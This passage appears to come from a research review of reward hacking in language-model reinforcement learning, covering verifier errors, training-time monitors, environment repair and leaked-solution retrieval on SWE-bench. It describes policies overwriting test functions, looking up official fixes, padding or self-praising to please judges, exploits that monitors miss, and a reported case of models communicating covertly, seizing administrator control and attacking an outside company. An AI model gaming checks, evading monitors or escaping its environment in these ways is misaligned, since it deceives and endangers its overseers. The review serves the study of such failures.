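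They predicted this, but the evidence is thin. If the two estimates are about equally uncertain, they differ by only about 1.6 standard errors. A stronger version of Qwen lost no more than the standard one, and doubling the training of the weak Phi model made it pad its explanations without measurably lowering its score. Damage may therefore require a minimum level of competence but not keep rising beyond it.

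Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give stronger evidence that errors of the same size can have very different effects. They trained Qwen3-4B with an LLM judge and added the same bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. The table shows the step at which gaming began.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Medical questions |
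|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases that give a blessing | Never | 68 |
| A fixed format | 301 | Never |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |

In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, while the particular words were about equally common in both. On both tasks, the less a feature went with good answers, the later gaming began. Once gaming had begun, the difficulty of producing a feature also mattered. The fixed format spread most slowly, and the model produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

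Short experiments may miss exploitation that starts late, as self-praise did. Egashira and colleagues saw rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers fade, but they ended training at step 500. Self-praise also accompanied poor answers, and it rose sharply only at around step 470. On medical questions, the final policy trained with the bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without it. The two features that the policy never exploited may also have needed more training.

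Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of a verifier's strength for predicting whether a policy will game it. Removing thousands of errors can have no effect if the policy would never have exploited them, while removing one small error can prevent a collapse. If the easiest remaining exploit is hard to produce or tends to accompany bad answers, a repair may only delay gaming.

Selection error is a better measure, but it still depends on which responses the tester thinks to include. Arunkumar V and colleagues included padded explanations in their test set. Without those explanations, the sufficiency check would probably have ranked most pairs correctly, and the audit would have given little warning. Sampling responses from the policy would show which exploits it already uses, but not which ones it will learn.

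How far these results carry over to frontier training is uncertain. The policies had at most 9 billion parameters, most tasks were short and artificial, and many settings were run only once. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that trained a policy on faulty rewards, 44 of which used a Qwen model. The experiments with systematic errors also planted only one kind of error at a time, so they can't show gaming relocate from one kind to another, as the runs in which Lyu and colleagues blocked one of several exploits can.

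## Training pipelines that patch the verifier as new exploits appear

In the experiments with planted errors, the verifier stayed the same throughout training, but developers of large models rarely leave it unchanged. When they notice a policy gaming the reward, they fix the tests, close the leak or add a monitor, and continue training. Their reports show what happens after a repair in realistic conditions, but usually lack a matched run without the repair. Developers also often measure whether a repair worked with the same tool they used to make it.

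### Shortcuts that survived a cleanup

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team trained agents to fix reported bugs in real software projects. The official fixes were public, so an agent could look them up. Before training, the team deleted the part of each project's history that came after the bug, and turned off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then searched the agents' runs for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour.

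After this cleanup, agents that retrieved an existing solution passed the tests more often than average (72.34% against 59.99%), but retrieval was rare, at 4.32% of runs. Pass rates were below average for agents that tampered with the evaluation scripts and for the other four behaviours that exploit the environment itself, such as overfitting to visible tests (51.62%). Agents that searched outside sources for information about the fix passed at close to the average rate (61.69%).

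Despite these figures, exploiting the environment may still have helped agents earn rewards. Agents overfitted to visible tests in 30% of runs, and about 15% of all runs both overfitted and earned a reward, compared with 3% that retrieved a solution and earned one. Agents may also tamper mainly when they are stuck, which would give tampering a low pass rate even if it helped. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a shortcut spreads if it does better than the other attempts at that task. These figures are averages over all tasks, so they can't show whether that happened.

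The team also filtered out tasks whose descriptions were unclear or didn't match their tests. These faults were much more common among tasks that a model never solved in repeated attempts. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The filter may also reduce gaming, because faulty tests can encourage it.

### A monitor that the team kept updating

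The Qwen team argues that cleaning the environment in advance can't prevent every shortcut, because some depend on where the agent looks for information. It therefore added a monitor that checks the record of each run, including commands, network requests and edited files, and lowers the reward when it finds a suspicious pattern. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examines a sample of new runs, giving priority to those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. The team adds recurring shortcuts to the patterns the monitor checks for and continues training with the updated monitor.

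The table compares policies trained without and with the monitor. A flagged pass is a run that passed the tests but set off the monitor.

| Benchmark | Unflagged passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% to 64.98% | 41.35% to 0.70% | 77.84% to 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% to 66.33% | 23.76% to 0.84% | 74.49% to 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% to 50.27% | 20.61% to 0.13% | 54.04% to 50.40% |
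| Average | 40.22% to 60.53% | 28.57% to 0.56% | 68.79% to 61.09% |

Without the monitor, unflagged passes fell sharply late in training while the overall pass rate held up, a pattern that suggests gaming. This fall did not occur with the monitor.

The same monitor shaped the reward and counted the results, so if the policy had moved to a shortcut that wasn't on the list, its passes would count as clean. The 0.56% therefore includes only gaming that the monitor detects, and the true rate could be higher. The regular reviews reduce this risk because they include passing runs that the monitor didn't flag, but a shortcut that also looks legitimate to the reviewer would still go undetected.

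The team also didn't compare its updated monitor with one that stayed fixed. The experiment is good evidence that a monitor changed the policy's behaviour, but it can't show that the updates were necessary, which is the main claim of *The Verification Horizon*.

### How much of the improvement is real

Counting every flagged pass as a failure makes the unmonitored policy look worse than it is, because an agent that looks up a fix might have been able to write one itself. The alternative is to block the leaks and rerun the agent.

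In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro before and after blocking access to leaked solutions. In the default setup, the agent used leaked material in 19 of 60 trials and passed 39 of the 60. It found the official fix in the project's history in 17 trials, read the tests that accompanied the fix in 13, and downloaded source code in seven, with some trials involving more than one of these. After they deleted the later history and blocked outgoing network traffic, their audit found no use of leaked solutions, and the agent passed 30 of 60 trials.

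If all 19 trials with leaked material passed, only 20 of the 39 passes came without it. The agent passed 30 trials when it couldn't look up the answer, so it probably could have solved about half of the 19 tasks by itself. The sample is small, and the drop from 39 to 30 is only about 1.7 standard errors, assuming the two sets of trials are independent.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a larger test by the coding company Cursor. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Counting those as failures would cut the model's score from 87.1% to about 32%. But when Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the score fell only to 73.0%. The model could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer.

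Applying these fractions to the Qwen results considerably reduces the monitor's estimated benefit. If the unmonitored policy could have solved half of its flagged tasks honestly, its true pass rate would be about 54.5%, and the monitor's benefit would be 6 points instead of 20. If it could have solved three-quarters, the benefit would almost disappear. Both estimates are rough because Claude Opus 4.8 is a different model from Qwen, and a policy that training has rewarded for finding answers may have become worse at working them out.

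Running both Qwen policies in a sealed environment would settle the question, but no outside group appears to have published such a test. The closest is *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), which evaluates four Qwen models on SWE-bench Pro with the later history removed and treats the resulting scores as the cleaner estimate of their ability to repair code. The four models don't include the monitored policy.

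Cursor's results support the Qwen team's broader argument that a verifier can become inadequate as models improve. Sealing the environment lowered Claude Opus 4.6's SWE-bench Pro score by less than a point and Claude Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points. But Jain found generally smaller gaps for GPT models and no similar increase.

Sealing prevents an agent from using a deleted fix even when monitoring would have missed it. But sealing doesn't make lenient tests any stricter.

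### Penalising, discarding or repairing

A developer who detects an exploit during training can reduce the reward for the response that used it, leave that response out of training, or fix the environment so that the exploit stops working.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that leaving responses out can fail to prevent gaming even when the detector is perfect. The policy in these experiments wrote programs and could also overwrite the function that tested them. A monitor with access to the true results removed every response that passed only because of the overwriting, but gaming still emerged in four of ten runs.

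Some responses overwrote the test function and also solved the problem. The filter kept these because they were correct, so training reinforced the overwriting along with the solution. The policy became more likely to overwrite the tests even when its solution was wrong. This is an example of the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe. Discarding a response also doesn't make the policy less likely to produce it again, whereas a penalty does.

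Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 that used exploits, so it could already game tests. They then trained it for 160 steps on 256 software projects with eight kinds of loophole. In the runs below, a separate auditor scored every response against the ground truth and had no influence on training, which avoids the main weakness of the Qwen comparison.

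When a response looks suspicious, the repair system leaves its reward unchanged and has a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write a patch for the environment. The patch takes effect only if the task and its existing tests are intact, the exploit now fails, and known good solutions still pass. The system also tries successful patches on similar projects.

| Response to gaming | Share of training responses that gamed the tests | Step at which gaming took off | New tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts |
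|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 72 | 21.67% |
| KL penalty | 30.50% | 83 | 22.50% |
| Penalty from a model that reads the reasoning and code | 39.55% | 67 | 24.17% |
| Remove the whole task | 44.62% | 57 | 21.67% |
| Penalty from a detector that inspects and runs the code | 0.14% | Never | 38.33% |
| Discard the response, same detector | 0.23% | Never | 40.00% |
| Repair the environment, same detector | 0.06% | Never | 46.67% |

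The KL penalty only delayed gaming. Gaming took off 11 steps later than in the run with no defence, but in the last ten steps it was about as common (67% and 66%). Removing tasks made gaming take off sooner, and by step 55 the detector had flagged all but five of the 256 projects.

The penalty based on the model's reasoning failed because the monitor caught less than 1% of the exploits after step 67. The same monitoring model did far better when it saw only the code, with gaming at 0.25%. A monitor can therefore look effective at the start of training and miss nearly all exploits within a hundred steps.

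The methods in the last three rows of the table used the same detector, and gaming almost vanished with all of them. Most of the reduction therefore came from good detection, and repair added little. The clearer advantage of repair was that the policy learned more. Lu and colleagues give two reasons for this. When the detector raises a false alarm, a penalty punishes a correct solution. On hard tasks, few responses pass, and discarding them can leave the policy with nothing to learn from.

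That advantage is less certain than the table suggests. The experiment had 20 runs across about as many settings. The significance tests account for differences between tasks but not between runs, and even so, the lead over discarding responses was only just significant (p = 0.043). The ten-run experiment with perfect filtering also shows why one successful run with a filter isn't reassuring.

### What online repair can miss

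Lu and colleagues prove that their method gives the policy no immediate incentive to hide an exploit, because the detector doesn't affect the current reward. But the proof covers only a single step. Over many steps, training can still favour exploits that the detector misses, because they never trigger a repair and so keep earning a reward while repairs eliminate other exploits.

They also prove that false alarms do no lasting damage. If the detector flags a correct solution, the system would need a patch that rejects it but accepts the known good ones. They assume that the tests treat all correct solutions alike, so no such patch exists. But real tests often accept some correct solutions and reject others. Rajan and Liu et al. both found tests that reject valid fixes, and a patch could also reject an unusual solution that the detector had wrongly flagged.

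A separate experiment used 32 projects without the obvious loopholes. The policy couldn't alter the tests or find leaked data, but each project had only two or three test cases. Isolating the tests repaired none of these projects. The system instead generated five new inputs for each task and compared the outputs of programs that had passed. If the outputs differed, at least one program was wrong, and the repair model wrote new tests to determine which. This cut gaming about tenfold. Programs that share a mistake will produce the same output, so the system also checks matching outputs against the task description, a check that again depends on a detector's judgement.

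There is some evidence against relocation. Lu and colleagues tested the final policy on 64 tasks with two kinds of loophole absent from its training, and it didn't exploit them. Repairing environments during training also gave better results than repairing them once beforehand, which supports continued updating. The Qwen experiment lacked this comparison. However, the detectors suited the loopholes the researchers had included, and the model writing the repairs was eight times the size of the policy. A laboratory training its strongest model can't use a much stronger one to write the patches.

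### Judges that needed one more check

*Gaia2* describes a patch that seems to have worked on the first attempt. The agent carries out tasks on a simulated phone, and the verifier compares each change the agent makes with a reference. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while an LLM judge compares free text. In a test on 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs that the verifier accepted were successful, compared with 53% of those accepted by an LLM judge alone.

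Yet an early version was open to the exploit described earlier, in which the policy overwhelmed the LLM judge with complex code. This happened in search tasks, where the agent changes nothing except by sending the user a final answer. The exact checks therefore had little to examine, and the reward depended mostly on the LLM judge. After adding a style check, the developers saw no gaming in later experiments. They report closing this one exploit but give no gaming rates, so it is unclear how much gaming remained.

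Their tests of the verifier also help explain why they didn't foresee the problem. They altered reference solutions in ways that should or shouldn't affect the verdict and checked that it changed only when it should. As they point out, such tests catch only behaviour that someone has anticipated. The labelled runs came from running various models on the benchmark, which is unlikely to produce an exploit that a policy develops under training.

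The web-page judges in *The Verification Horizon* needed a larger change. The Qwen team first used a judge that read a page's source code, looked at screenshots and scored a checklist. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.91), but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. When judges of this kind supplied the reward, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code.

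The replacement tests the page in a browser. One model plans actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and software carries them out. A judge then scores recordings of what happened. Policies trained this way scored higher on test tasks, and the length of their code stayed stable.

The team credits the use of live behaviour instead of source code. That probably explains most of the result, though the new judge still receives the source code along with the recordings. Stable length shows that the policy stopped using one exploit, but it doesn't rule out others, such as pages that work for the actions the planner tends to choose and fail for the rest.

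### Reports from other laboratories

Technical reports from late 2026 suggest that repairs during training have become routine. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports auditing its environments before training, then merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single run. Some public environments leaked answers through the project's history or the names of hidden tests. Others were broken, including 982 tasks in one collection that lacked programs they needed. Only some of the 305 fixes closed exploits, so the total measures how much maintenance the environments required.

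*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's model, describes using an agent to search for exploits before the policy finds them. The agent tries known ways to game each environment and looks for new ones. It found many that the developers had never seen in training and that their cleanup procedures didn't cover. This is evidence that a verifier can still be exploitable when no gaming appears in training. The policy may not have reached the remaining exploits yet, which is what we would expect if a cleanup had only delayed gaming.

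Laboratories also differ in how they handle the exploits they find. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs each submitted patch in a separate environment, has a judge examine those that pass, and gives confirmed exploits zero reward. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports excluding confirmed exploits from training and using them to improve the blocking rules. By the reasoning above, exclusion alone could let related habits spread, so much of the protection may come from the improved rules.

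*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most serious account of gaming after a repair. It reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this when the system crashed in early July 2026, then withdrew the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

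This looks like relocation on a much larger scale than in any of the controlled experiments. The patch may not have caused the move, since the models might have found the second route anyway. But closing the first route delayed the cheating by only days, perhaps because the models could still gain by cheating on tasks they couldn't solve honestly. Rogero describes the same pattern in less dramatic cases, including agents that looked for other commands after the Qwen team blocked some of their access to GitHub.

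### Can the verifier keep up?

A monitor meant to prevent gaming becomes part of the verifier if it affects the reward. Adding monitors may make the remaining exploits rarer or harder to reach, but it doesn't change the policy's incentive to exploit the verifier. The policy can also get more feedback whenever the developer runs more training, while the verifier improves only when a person or another model correctly recognises a new exploit.

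The Qwen team largely accepts this. It concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so the verifier must improve too. On this view, each version of the verifier is useful for a while, then stops providing guidance, either because the policy has learned to game it or because every response scores well.

*The Verification Horizon* supports its argument partly with Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can correctly answer, for every possible program, a non-trivial question about what the program does. This support is weaker than it looks, because a verifier doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject any program that it can't prove correct, which produces false negatives instead of false positives. The practical obstacle, which the paper puts first, is that nobody can write down everything a user wants.

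Developers who improve the verifier alongside the policy also need a way to tell whether each update has helped. Wan and colleagues point out that training changes the responses a verifier receives, so the accuracy measured at its release no longer applies. A developer who updates a monitor every few hundred steps would need newly labelled responses just as often.

Updating a verifier can make it worse, as the Qwen team found with an agent that inspects and scores large programming projects. Early versions of this judge read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading them, or excused failed tests. The team added instructions to prevent each fault, and over four versions the judge's success at picking the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. It dropped to 59.6% in a fifth version, which had longer lists of forbidden commands and more procedural rules. The team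 concluded that the extra rules had overwhelmed the model and went back to version four.
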